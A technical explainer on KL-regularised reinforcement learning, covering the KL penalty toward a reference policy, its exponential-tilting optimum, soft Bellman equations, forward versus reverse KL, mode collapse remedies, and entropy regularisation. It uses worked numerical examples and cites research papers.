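# Regularised learning and planning toward a reference policy: the KL penalty, trust regions, entropy and human imitation models

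## What does it mean to learn or plan toward a reference policy?

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts repeatedly in an environment and receives numerical rewards. Ordinarily its only aim is to collect as much reward as possible. KL-regularised methods also penalise the agent for any departure from a reference policy that the designer has chosen. They usually measure departure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Robot controllers, Go programs, agents for the board game Diplomacy and chatbots have all used some version of this penalty, though their designers choose different references and often give different reasons for using a penalty. The reference is also called the prior, anchor, base policy or default policy.

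### States, actions and values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) introduces the basic terms with a vertical corridor of five cells. The episode ends when the agent enters the top or bottom cell, and only entering the bottom cell gives a reward, which is 1. The *state* is the cell the agent occupies, and the *actions* are up and down. A *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives on the second step and 0.81 if it arrives on the third.

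The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state onward. Suppose the agent starts in the middle cell. A policy that always moves down enters the goal on the second step, so the value is 0.9. A policy that flips a fair coin at every step sometimes exits at the wrong end, so the value is only about 0.38. The *Q-value* of an action is the expected return from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. Under the coin-flip policy, moving down from the middle cell has a Q-value of 0.60 and moving up has a Q-value of 0.15. The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus the state's value, which here is about 0.22 for down and −0.22 for up.

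An agent can find a better policy by planning or by learning. *Planning* uses a model of the environment to compute a better action before acting. With a map of the corridor, for example, the agent can work backwards from the goal without taking a step. The cell beside the goal is worth 1, the middle cell 0.9 and the far cell 0.81, and the best action in every cell is down. *Learning* uses experience to change the policy. Without a map, the agent has to move about. After each move, it can shift its estimate for the cell it left toward the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the cell it reached, and improve its policy as the estimates improve. Many game programs learn a policy over millions of games and then plan at each move by searching through possible continuations.

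### KL divergence

The KL divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

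Suppose a bent coin lands heads 90% of the time and a fair coin 50%. KL(bent‖fair) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.37 nats. With the roles exchanged, KL(fair‖bent) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), about 0.51 nats. The order matters, which is one reason "KL distance" is only a colloquial term, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A two-headed coin makes the asymmetry extreme. KL(bent‖two-headed) contains the term 0.1 ln(0.1/0) and is infinite, because the bent coin sometimes lands tails and the two-headed coin never does. KL(two-headed‖bent) is only ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats.

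The usual penalty is the *reverse KL*, KL(π‖π_ref), where π is the agent's policy and π_ref is the reference. If the policy gives any probability to an action the reference never takes, the penalty is infinite and no finite reward can make up for it. Dropping an action incurs a much smaller penalty. If the reference chooses evenly between two actions and the policy drops one, the penalty is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The reverse KL therefore discourages a policy from adding new actions far more than from dropping existing ones. Neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice actions that are very unlikely under the reference are heavily penalised rather than impossible. Always taking an action to which the reference gives a one-in-a-million chance incurs a penalty of about 13.8 nats. The *forward KL*, KL(π_ref‖π), instead penalises the policy for giving too little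 probability to actions the reference takes.

### The penalised objective

Putting reward and penalty together gives the quantity that the agent maximises:

J(π) = E_π [ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ − β KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π_ref(·|sₜ) ) ) ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, sₜ is the state, and E_π is the average over the episodes that π produces. The coefficient β, in units of reward per nat, sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. Only its size relative to the reward matters, since multiplying both by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Some papers divide the reward by a constant and leave the KL term alone, which is equivalent.

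Comparing three policies in the corridor shows the effect of the penalty. The coin-flipper is the reference policy, the agent starts in the middle cell, and γ stays at 0.9.

| Policy | Expected return | KL to reference (discounted nats) | J at β = 0.05 | J at β = 0.5 | J at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin (the reference) | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Down nine times in ten | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
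| Always down | 0.90 | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.24 | −0.42 |

When the penalty for divergence is small, the policy that ignores the reference is the best of the three. At β = 0.5 the compromise is best, and at β = 1 staying with the coin is better than either alternative. A policy closer to the coin than either alternative would do better still. The best policy overall has an exact formula, which multiplies each action's reference probability by an exponential of that action's value.

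Because the penalty is part of the return, the agent has to count future as well as current divergence. Without discounting, the expected sum of the per-step penalties equals the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole episodes. This is because the probability of an episode is a product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The environment's probabilities are the same under either policy, so they cancel in the ratio of the episode's probabilities under the two policies. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to treat a language model's answer either as one large action or as a series of small ones, with the same total penalty.

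A designer can also limit the KL divergence instead of penalising it. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010) maximises return while keeping the KL divergence from the observed behaviour below a limit ε. In the corridor, a limit of one nat rules out always moving down (1.32 nats) but allows moving down nine times in ten (0.82), and this would not change if the goal were worth ten times as much. Under a penalty with a fixed weight of β = 0.5, making the goal worth ten times as much has the same effect as cutting β to 0.05, and always moving down becomes worthwhile. The two methods are closely related, because solving the constrained problem produces a multiplier that plays the same role as β. The designer either fixes the divergence and lets the multiplier adjust, or fixes β and lets the divergence adjust.

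Which of the two is easier to work with depends on how well β can be chosen in advance. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that a single β rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of the same one. One of their remedies is to set a target divergence for each update, double β when the measured divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, and halve it when the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5. Their divergence runs from the old policy to the new one, so it is not the reverse KL of the formula above. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the four fixed values of β they tried scored between 0.62 and 0.72, and the three targets between 0.68 and 0.74. That margin is slim with three runs per task, and the more practical benefit may be that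 the starting value of β hardly matters. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that language model runs with the same β but different random seeds ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they too adjusted β to keep the divergence near a target, changing it by at most 2% at a time.

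### Four kinds of reference

The formula leaves the choice of π_ref open, and most of the differences between methods come from that choice. Four are common:

- The uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability, keeps the agent's behaviour random enough to go on trying things and to avoid staking everything on value estimates that may be too high.
- The agent's own previous policy keeps each update small, so that one batch of misleading experience cannot wreck what the agent has already learned.
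- An imitation model, which predicts what human players would do, keeps a strong agent's play recognisably human.
- A pretrained or fine-tuned language model keeps the text fluent and on topic while training pushes it toward higher reward.

Unlike the other references, the previous policy changes during training. The reference is reset to the agent's current policy after each update, so the penalty limits how much the policy changes in one update but doesn't necessarily limit which policy the agent ends up with. A fixed reference keeps drawing the agent toward the same policy throughout training, and so influences the final policy.

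The simplest way to build an imitation model is *behavioural cloning*. The designer collects pairs of states and actions from demonstrators, such as chess positions and the moves people played in them, and trains a network to give the demonstrated actions as high a probability as possible. The training uses no reward. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu et al., 2021) uses models of this kind, including three chess networks called Maia, each trained on roughly 10 million online games by players in a narrow band of ratings. A little over half the time, the Maia networks pick the move that a player of the matching strength made. The strongest network imitates people rated 1900 to 1999 but plays clearly below that level, except in the fastest games, where people have hardly any time to plan.

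Behavioural cloning also minimises a KL divergence, but with the two policies in the opposite order from the KL penalty. The forward KL from the demonstrators to the model is the average log-probability that the demonstrators give their own actions, minus the average log-probability that the model gives those actions. Training cannot change the first term, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. Lambert gives this derivation for language models. The forward direction encourages a clone to spread its probability over everything the demonstrators did, including their mistakes. The reverse KL penalty then lets a reward-seeking agent narrow that spread.

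A language model fits the same scheme. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and pretraining on human writing amounts to very large-scale behavioural cloning. The third and fourth kinds of reference therefore differ mainly in what the designer wants from them.

### Where the idea came from

The penalty began as a way to make control problems easier to solve. Control theorists usually minimise costs, while reinforcement learning maximises rewards, but a change of sign converts one into the other, as the survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) considers a controller that directly sets the probabilities of moving from each state to the next, and is penalised by the KL divergence of these probabilities from those of the uncontrolled system. Because the reference here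 is a physical process, the infinite penalty naturally means that the controller cannot make a transition that is impossible for the uncontrolled system.

In an ordinary problem, the equation relating each state's value to the values of its successors is nonlinear because it includes a search for the best action. With Todorov's KL penalty, the best action has a closed form, so no search is needed, and an exponential of the value obeys a linear equation that standard matrix methods can solve. Todorov also derived a version that learns from samples. In grid worlds, it matched Q-learning, a standard method, on small problems and converged faster on larger ones.

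*Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) named this class of problems *KL control*. It writes the entire cost as one divergence between distributions over trajectories, so finding a good controller becomes a problem of statistical inference, and existing statistical approximations can be used to solve it. Kappen's path integral control (2005) is a special case with continuous time and Gaussian noise, where the divergence reduces to a familiar engineering cost, the square of the force that the controller applies.

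Peters and colleagues limited how far a new policy could diverge from the data for a different reason. An agent that chooses its next policy purely by estimated return will drop actions it has barely tried, and so lose the information it would need to correct the mistake. They also found that staying close to a poor starting policy can limit improvement. In simulated robot table tennis, a system that began with a success rate of about 24% often stalled at about 39%, while better starting policies led to rates of up to about 59%.

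Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) extended the use of a reference policy to sequence generation in *Sequence Tutor*. They trained a network to predict the next note in melodies, froze a copy as the reference, and rewarded a second copy for following rules of music theory. Earlier work had generally used the trained network only as a starting point, which reward training then overwrote. Jaques and colleagues wanted to preserve what the network had learned because they considered neither the data nor the hand-written rules a reliable guide to good music on their own. Listeners rated the new melodies as significantly more pleasing than those of the original network. The same method, applied to strings that encode molecules, produced a higher share of chemically valid ones.

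Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from this work and applied it to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. They replaced the hand-written rules with a reward model trained on people's choices between samples of text. They gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the output varied, it keeps the policy within the range of text where the reward model's scores are meaningful, and in their style tasks it kept the text coherent by holding the policy close to the reference, since the human judges assessed only style. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, most implementations of training from human feedback still include a KL penalty toward a reference model.

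## Which policy does the penalty produce?

For a single decision, the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty has an exact formula. The formula multiplies each action's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the action's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Statisticians call this *exponential tilting*.

Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference policy chooses them with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, so it usually takes the worst action and rarely takes the best.

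### The one-step solution

The agent maximises

J(π) = Σₐ π(a) r(a) − β Σₐ π(a) ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

and its probabilities must sum to one. The usual way to handle such a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier λ: subtract λ(Σₐ π(a) − 1) from the objective, then set the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero. For every action this gives

r(a) − β ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) ) − β − λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives π_ref(a) exp(r(a)/β) times a factor that contains only β and λ. That factor is the same for every action, so it has to be whatever makes the probabilities sum to one:

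π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp( r(a)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σₐ π_ref(a) exp( r(a)/β )

Brown and colleagues give the derivation in this form. The objective is strictly concave, so this is its only maximum.

With β = 1, the three exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37, which sum to Z = 1.75, and dividing by Z gives about 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. The expected reward rises from 0.35 under the reference to 0.81, and the new policy's divergence from the reference is 0.25 nats.

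The penalised value of π* follows from the same formula. Taking logarithms gives ln(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) = r(a)/β − ln Z. The average of the left side over π* is the KL divergence, so the average reward minus β times the divergence equals β ln Z. In the example this is ln 1.75, or about 0.56, which matches 0.81 − 0.25. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the policy and its value together as a lemma.

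The penalty term for an action, β ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)), grows as the policy gives that action more probability. At the optimum π*, the reward minus this term equals 0.56 for each of A, B and C, so shifting probability from one action to another would not increase the objective.

### What β controls

| β | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
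| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 1.11 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000003 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 2.00 | 2.99 | 1.70 |
| Near zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.00 | 2 |

As β grows, every exponential approaches 1 and the policy approaches the reference. As β shrinks toward zero, the policy approaches always choosing the best action, C, and the divergence approaches ln(1/0.05), or 3.00 nats, because the reference gives C a probability of 0.05. If several actions tied for best, they would share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities.

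The odds between any two actions do not involve Z:

ln( π*(a) / π*(b) ) = ln( π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) ) / β

So β sets how much extra reward an action needs to make up for being unlikely under the reference. B overtakes A when β falls below 1/ln(0.70/0.25), about 0.97, and C overtakes B below 1/ln(0.25/0.05), about 0.62. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested a prediction of this kind in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, using a problem with 100 actions. Its two good regions had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the reference favoured the 0.75 region. The formula predicts a switch to the higher-reward region at β ≈ 0.13, and the trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

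The formula also gives zero probability to any action that the reference never takes, consistent with the infinite penalty on such actions. A fourth action, D, with zero reference probability would have a tilted weight of zero, because that weight is the reference probability times a finite number.

Conversely, any action that the reference takes keeps some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this that the penalty prevents *mode collapse*, in which a policy settles on one or a few outputs. The mathematics is right, but the guarantee is weak in practice. At β = 0.1, the agent would choose A about three times in a hundred million.

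### Several steps

When actions have later consequences, the same formula applies in each state, with an action's Q-value, net of future penalties, in place of its reward. The *soft Bellman equations* define this Q-value:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ V*(s′) ]

V*(s) = β ln Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp( Q*(s,a)/β )

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (Q*(s,a) − V*(s)) / β )

Here s′ is the next state. The second line is the one-step value β ln Z. In ordinary planning, the value of a state is the largest Q-value available there. The soft version lies between that maximum and the average under the reference, and β determines where. If episodes have a fixed length, an agent can solve the equations by working backwards from the last step. Otherwise, it can start from any guess and apply the equations repeatedly, and each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ.

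Suppose the agent must first choose whether to stop and collect a reward of 1 or continue to the choice among A, B and C. The reference policy gives each option probability 0.5, and there is no discounting. Without a penalty, continuing is worth 2, so the agent should continue. With β = 1, continuing is worth only 0.56 because taking C often would mean a large divergence later. The agent therefore stops about 61% of the time. With β = 0.1, continuing is worth 1.70 and the agent almost always continues.

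The equations also measure how much a policy loses by differing from π*. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proves an identity that goes back to earlier work:

V*(s) − V^π(s) = β E_π [ Σₜ γᵗ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π*(·|sₜ) ) ]

The shortfall of any policy π is β times its expected summed divergence from the optimal policy π*. Liu proves this by first showing that taking one step with π from a state and then following π* loses β times the divergence in that state, and then adding up these losses along the trajectories that π produces.

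We can check this with the reference policy from the two-step example. At β = 1, its value at the start is 0.675, while the optimal value is about 0.804. Its divergence from π* is 0.024 nats at the first choice and 0.209 at the second. The policy reaches the second choice half the time, so the total divergence is 0.024 + 0.5 × 0.209, or about 0.129, which equals the difference between the two values.

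Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same problem as minimising KL(π‖π*). This is useful when nobody can compute π* directly. When each state has only a few actions, an algorithm can estimate the Q-values and compute the policy from them. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in a method that learns from expert demonstrations. For whole answers from a language model, Z is a sum over every possible text, so training has to approach π* by adjusting the network a little at a time.

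The identity also shows that when β is small, a policy can be far from π* and lose little penalised reward. At β = 0.001, a policy ten nats away from π* loses only 0.01, so training may do little to close the gap.

### The Bayesian reading

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the tilting formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. The evidence is an imaginary observation that the output is "optimal", and the probability of that observation rises exponentially with the reward.

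A probability cannot exceed one, so we first subtract 2 from each reward in the example, which gives −2, −1 and 0 and leaves π* unchanged. With β = 1, the observation then has probability 0.14 under A, 0.37 under B and 1 under C. Multiplying these by the prior gives 0.095, 0.092 and 0.050, and rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 again. At β = 0.5 the first two likelihoods fall to 0.02 and 0.14, so the same rewards are stronger evidence against A and B.

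On this reading, KL-penalised training is *variational inference*, which approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution a given model can represent. Here the closest distribution is the one that minimises KL(π‖π*), the quantity in the shortfall identity.

This reading changes the justification for the penalty, which designers often present as a safeguard on top of reward maximisation. Korbak and colleagues argue that reward maximisation alone is the wrong problem for a language model because, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, the optimal policy produces the highest-scoring text every time. They concede that one may want only the single best output in tasks such as translation, but point out that a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty.

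It also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. A designer can sample from the posterior without any training. In the example, the designer draws an action from the reference and keeps it with probability 0.14 if it is A, 0.37 if it is B and 1 if it is C. About 24% of draws are kept, and those follow π* exactly. A designer can also choose a different kind of evidence, such as giving zero weight to any text that contains forbidden words and leaving the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged. Because the target and the method are separate, the designer of a system that misbehaves can ask whether the target was wrong or the training failed to reach it.

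Korbak and colleagues doubt that reinforcement learning is a suitable framework for fine-tuning language models at all. They argue that reward maximisation without a divergence term degrades the text, while a method called Generative Distributional Control gets comparable results by minimising a divergence from a target without maximising a reward. This is good evidence that the choice of target matters more than whether the method is called reinforcement learning. It is less clear that the name does any harm, since maximising reward with a divergence penalty and minimising divergence from the target have the same optimum.

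The Bayesian reading has offered little practical guidance so far. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence in one large set of experiments, and that it offers little help in choosing β. The posterior also depends on the reward model for its evidence, and the reward model can be wrong. The equivalence holds for the optimum of an explicitly penalised objective, but many training runs stop early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) expresses doubt that the formal result applies to runs that limit divergence only by stopping early, but treats the result as suggestive of what happens in practice.

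Liu describes another complication, which arises when the environment is random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 2 or a state worth 0. The soft Bellman equations value it at the average, 1. Exact Bayesian inference conditions on success, which also makes the lucky outcome look more likely, so at β = 1 it values the action at ln(0.5e² + 0.5), about 1.43. An agent that planned by exact inference would choose this gamble over a certain 1.2. The variational version avoids this mistake by keeping the environment's true probabilities. Language models generating text don't face the problem, because adding a chosen token to a text always gives the same new text.

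### Forward KL

A designer can instead penalise the forward divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). The Lagrange condition becomes r(a) + β π_ref(a)/π(a) = Λ, where Λ is again a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, so the solution is

π(a) = β π_ref(a) / ( Λ − r(a) )

with Λ larger than the highest reward. GX-Chen and colleagues derive it for language models. In the example with β = 1, Λ is about 2.11 and the policy is about (0.33, 0.22, 0.44). C gets twice the probability that the reverse penalty gives it, and B ends up slightly below its reference probability.

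At low β, A's probability falls roughly in proportion to β under the forward penalty, but exponentially under the reverse penalty. The forward penalty therefore keeps the policy more spread out, though much of the spread goes to bad actions. With β = 0.1 it gives about (0.035, 0.025, 0.940), so A, which earns nothing, keeps more probability than B.

The forward penalty also doesn't confine the policy to what the reference does. If action D, which the reference never takes, has a reward of 3, the reverse penalty still rules it out. The forward penalty doesn't directly penalise D, and at β = 1 the optimal policy would choose it about 59% of the time. This is a serious drawback for a designer who wants to keep a system within the range of human behaviour.

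Textbooks often describe reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering", but this need not hold for policies trained with a KL penalty. The description comes from fitting a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to data with two peaks, where minimising reverse KL fits the curve to one peak and minimising forward KL spreads it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a flexible model can match both peaks with either KL. They also prove that maximising reward with a forward KL penalty is not, in general, equivalent to minimising a forward KL to any fixed target.

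Experiments suggest that the direction still matters in practice. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the forward and reverse penalties when training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mathematical reasoning. The reverse penalty worked better, and the paper suggests this was because the forward penalty kept the model more random than was useful. This fits the low-β numbers above. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) takes the opposite view and calls the divergence a neglected key to preserving diversity. It starts from the common finding that training on checkable answers makes a model more likely to succeed on its first attempt but often less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts.

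### Why the optimum can lack variety

Ziegler and colleagues said they used a penalty partly to keep outputs varied. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under common settings the optimal policy itself has little variety, so even flawless training would reduce variety. They informally define a policy as diverse if it gives every high-reward answer a high probability.

Unequal rewards cause trouble because the exponential magnifies their differences. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds between two answers by e¹⁰⁰, more than 10⁴³. In Bayesian terms, the evidence overwhelms any realistic prior. A slight preference in the reward, perhaps for one phrasing over another, then almost entirely determines which answer the policy gives.

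Equal rewards cause a different problem. In mathematics training, every correct answer typically earns 1 and every wrong one 0. The exponentials cancel in the odds between two correct answers, so those odds stay the same as under the reference. If B and C both had a reward of 1, B would remain five times as likely as C at every β. The same holds under forward KL, since Λ − r is then the same for both. Lowering β makes wrong answers less likely, but it doesn't raise the odds of rare correct answers relative to common ones. *SAGE* (2026) similarly argues that the reverse penalty neglects rare but correct lines of reasoning in reasoning models.

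Whether the equal-reward case counts as collapse depends partly on the comparison. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, treat the preserved odds as an advantage over *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. In a toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, GRPO, a standard algorithm, kept both regions at every positive β they tried, while self-distillation settled on one region at every β. With equal rewards, then, the optimum is as varied among correct answers as the reference was, but a pretrained model may already strongly favour one kind of solution.

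GX-Chen and colleagues also tested real language models. They rewarded Qwen2.5-3B equally for producing 1 or 2 in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs converged on a single number. In most of them it was 1, which the original model was already more likely to produce.

The optimum cannot fully explain the collapse, because any runs that collapsed to 2 settled on the answer that was less likely under the reference. By the shortfall identity, if the optimal policy gave 2 a probability of 0.3, always answering 2 at β = 0.001 would reduce penalised reward by only 0.001 × ln(1/0.3), or about 0.0012. With a difference that small, random variation in training could easily decide the result. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward collapse to reward maximisation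 itself, with the KL term only opposing that pressure.

The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards so that all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. The designer sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the good answers in a batch, the algorithm takes the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of every good answer y with

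r(z) + β ( ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) )

The added term cancels the reference's preference. In the three-action example with a threshold of 1, B is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while C gets 1 + β ln 5. At β = 1 the optimal policy becomes about (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), and as β falls it approaches (0, 0.5, 0.5). A low β now removes the bad action without favouring either good one. However, the optimal policy no longer reflects that C was originally worth twice as much as B, so the result depends heavily on where the designer puts the threshold. The algorithm adjusts rewards only for answers that the model has sampled, so it does not directly help an answer too rare to appear.

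In the number task, many MARA runs learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often, with no loss of accuracy. The gains on less artificial tasks are smaller. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat data and scored its answers to creative questions with a reward model not used in training. MARA scored 1.45 with the reverse penalty and 1.60 with the forward penalty, against 1.32 for GRPO and 1.28 for RLOO, another standard algorithm. The two MARA versions averaged 4.14 and 4.62 meaningfully distinct answers, against 3.96 for GRPO and 3.88 for RLOO. The standard errors are about 0.1 for the scores and 0.25 for the counts, so the reverse version's gain in variety is too small to distinguish from noise. Of the three diversity measures, the one based on the meaning of the text showed no improvement.

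In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the existing method, REINVENT, on average over five runs. Its molecules were about as structurally varied as REINVENT's.

The 2025 abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* stated that coverage depends primarily on factors other than the direction of the KL. The ICLR 2026 abstract makes the more careful claim that the reward, the reference, and the type and strength of the regulariser jointly define the target. This is more consistent with the experiments in which direction made a difference.

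Other remedies change other parts of the formula. *SAGE* reshapes the reference. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the probability the policy gives that outcome. Without any penalty, this makes an outcome's probability proportional to its reward. In the three-action example, the agent would then choose B a third of the time and C two-thirds of the time, and a KL penalty would pull that mixture back toward the reference.

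## How is it related to entropy regularisation and trust-region methods?

Entropy regularisation rewards an agent for acting randomly, and trust-region methods limit how much its policy can change in one update. Both are closely related to the KL penalty, which becomes an entropy bonus when the reference policy is uniform and a soft version of a trust region when the reference is the agent's previous policy.

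### Entropy as a KL penalty

The *entropy* of a policy in a given state measures how random its choice of action is:

H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) ln π(a)

It is zero when the policy always takes the same action, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when the policy chooses evenly among n actions. Splitting the logarithm in the KL divergence gives

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σₐ π(a) ln π(a) − Σₐ π(a) ln π_ref(a) = −H(π) − E_π[ ln π_ref(a) ]

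Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes the KL divergence as the cross-entropy minus the policy's entropy, H(π). The cross-entropy is the average of −ln π_ref over the policy's actions. If the reference is uniform over n actions, the cross-entropy is ln n, so the divergence is ln n − H(π). Subtracting β times the divergence is then the same as adding a bonus of βH(π) and subtracting the constant β ln n.

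In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C, a uniform reference gives a policy of about (0.09, 0.24, 0.67) at β = 1, whereas the reference that favoured A gave (0.40, 0.39, 0.21). The uniform reference raises the expected reward from 0.81 to 1.58, and the resulting policy has an entropy of 0.83 nats, out of a maximum of 1.10.

The constant makes no difference to a single decision, but an agent that acts repeatedly receives it at every step. If the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, the bonus and the penalty can rank policies differently. In the corridor at β = 0.5, with the KL penalty toward the coin-flipper, moving down nine times in ten scored 0.44 and flipping the coin scored 0.38. With an entropy bonus at the same β, moving down nine times in ten scores 1.21 and flipping the coin scores 1.48, because the coin-flipper stays in the corridor longer and collects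 more bonuses.

### Soft actor-critic

*Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning* maximises the return plus β times the policy's entropy in each state it visits. The best-known algorithm of this kind is soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues introduced for robot control in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). It trains an *actor* network, which chooses actions, and a *critic* network, which estimates Q-values.

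The agent stores every state, action, reward and next state in a memory. To train the critic, the algorithm draws stored steps and moves each estimate Q(s,a) toward

r + γ ( Q(s′,a′) − β ln π(a′|s′) )

where the current actor chooses a′. The term −β ln π(a′|s′) is the entropy bonus for one sampled action. A slowly updated copy of the critic supplies the Q-value in this target, so that the target does not shift with every adjustment. The algorithm then trains the actor to reduce the reverse KL from its policy to exp(Q/β)/Z, the exponential tilting of a uniform reference. The actor usually produces a bell curve over continuous actions, which cannot match the tilted distribution exactly, so training looks for the closest bell curve. Nobody has to compute Z, because it does not depend on the actor.

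Haarnoja and colleagues prove that alternating the two steps exactly leads to the best policy the actor can represent, if there are finitely many actions. The neural network version lacks this guarantee. Its main practical advantage is that it can learn from old experience, whereas TRPO and PPO, the trust-region methods described below, need fresh experience for nearly every update. The bonus also keeps the agent exploring while it abandons clearly bad actions, and splits probability evenly between actions that look equally good.

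The first version of soft actor-critic was sensitive to β because the right value depends on the scale of the rewards. In the follow-up paper *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) let the designer choose a target entropy instead. The algorithm raises β when the policy's entropy is below the target and lowers it when the entropy is above. They report that this largely removed the need to tune β for each task, and they used the method to train a real four-legged robot to walk and a robotic hand to manipulate objects.

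### What an informative reference adds

The formula for the divergence also implies that a KL penalty toward any reference is the same as an entropy bonus with a modified reward, r(a) + β ln π_ref(a). For the reference (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) at β = 1, the modified rewards of A, B and C are −0.36, −0.39 and −1.00. C has the highest original reward but the lowest modified reward, because the reference rarely takes it.

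This may explain why authors often use "entropy-regularised" for methods with a non-uniform reference. For example, *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, 2021) applies the term to a penalty on the KL divergence from a fixed initial policy.

An entropy bonus spreads probability over all actions, including bad ones, and this matters more as the number of actions grows. For example, suppose a language model chooses among 50,000 tokens, of which one is right and the rest are equally wrong. If the right token's reward is 5β higher than the others', its probability under an entropy bonus is only 0.3%. With a KL penalty toward a pretrained model that already gives the right token a probability of 50%, the same advantage raises it to 99.3%. To reach 90%, the right token needs an advantage of about 13β under the entropy bonus and 2.2β under the KL penalty.

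Taricco describes a similar problem in *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. A highly random policy often chooses actions that the recordings don't cover, and the agent's value estimates for these are unreliable. A reference policy fitted to the recorded behaviour steers the agent away from those actions.

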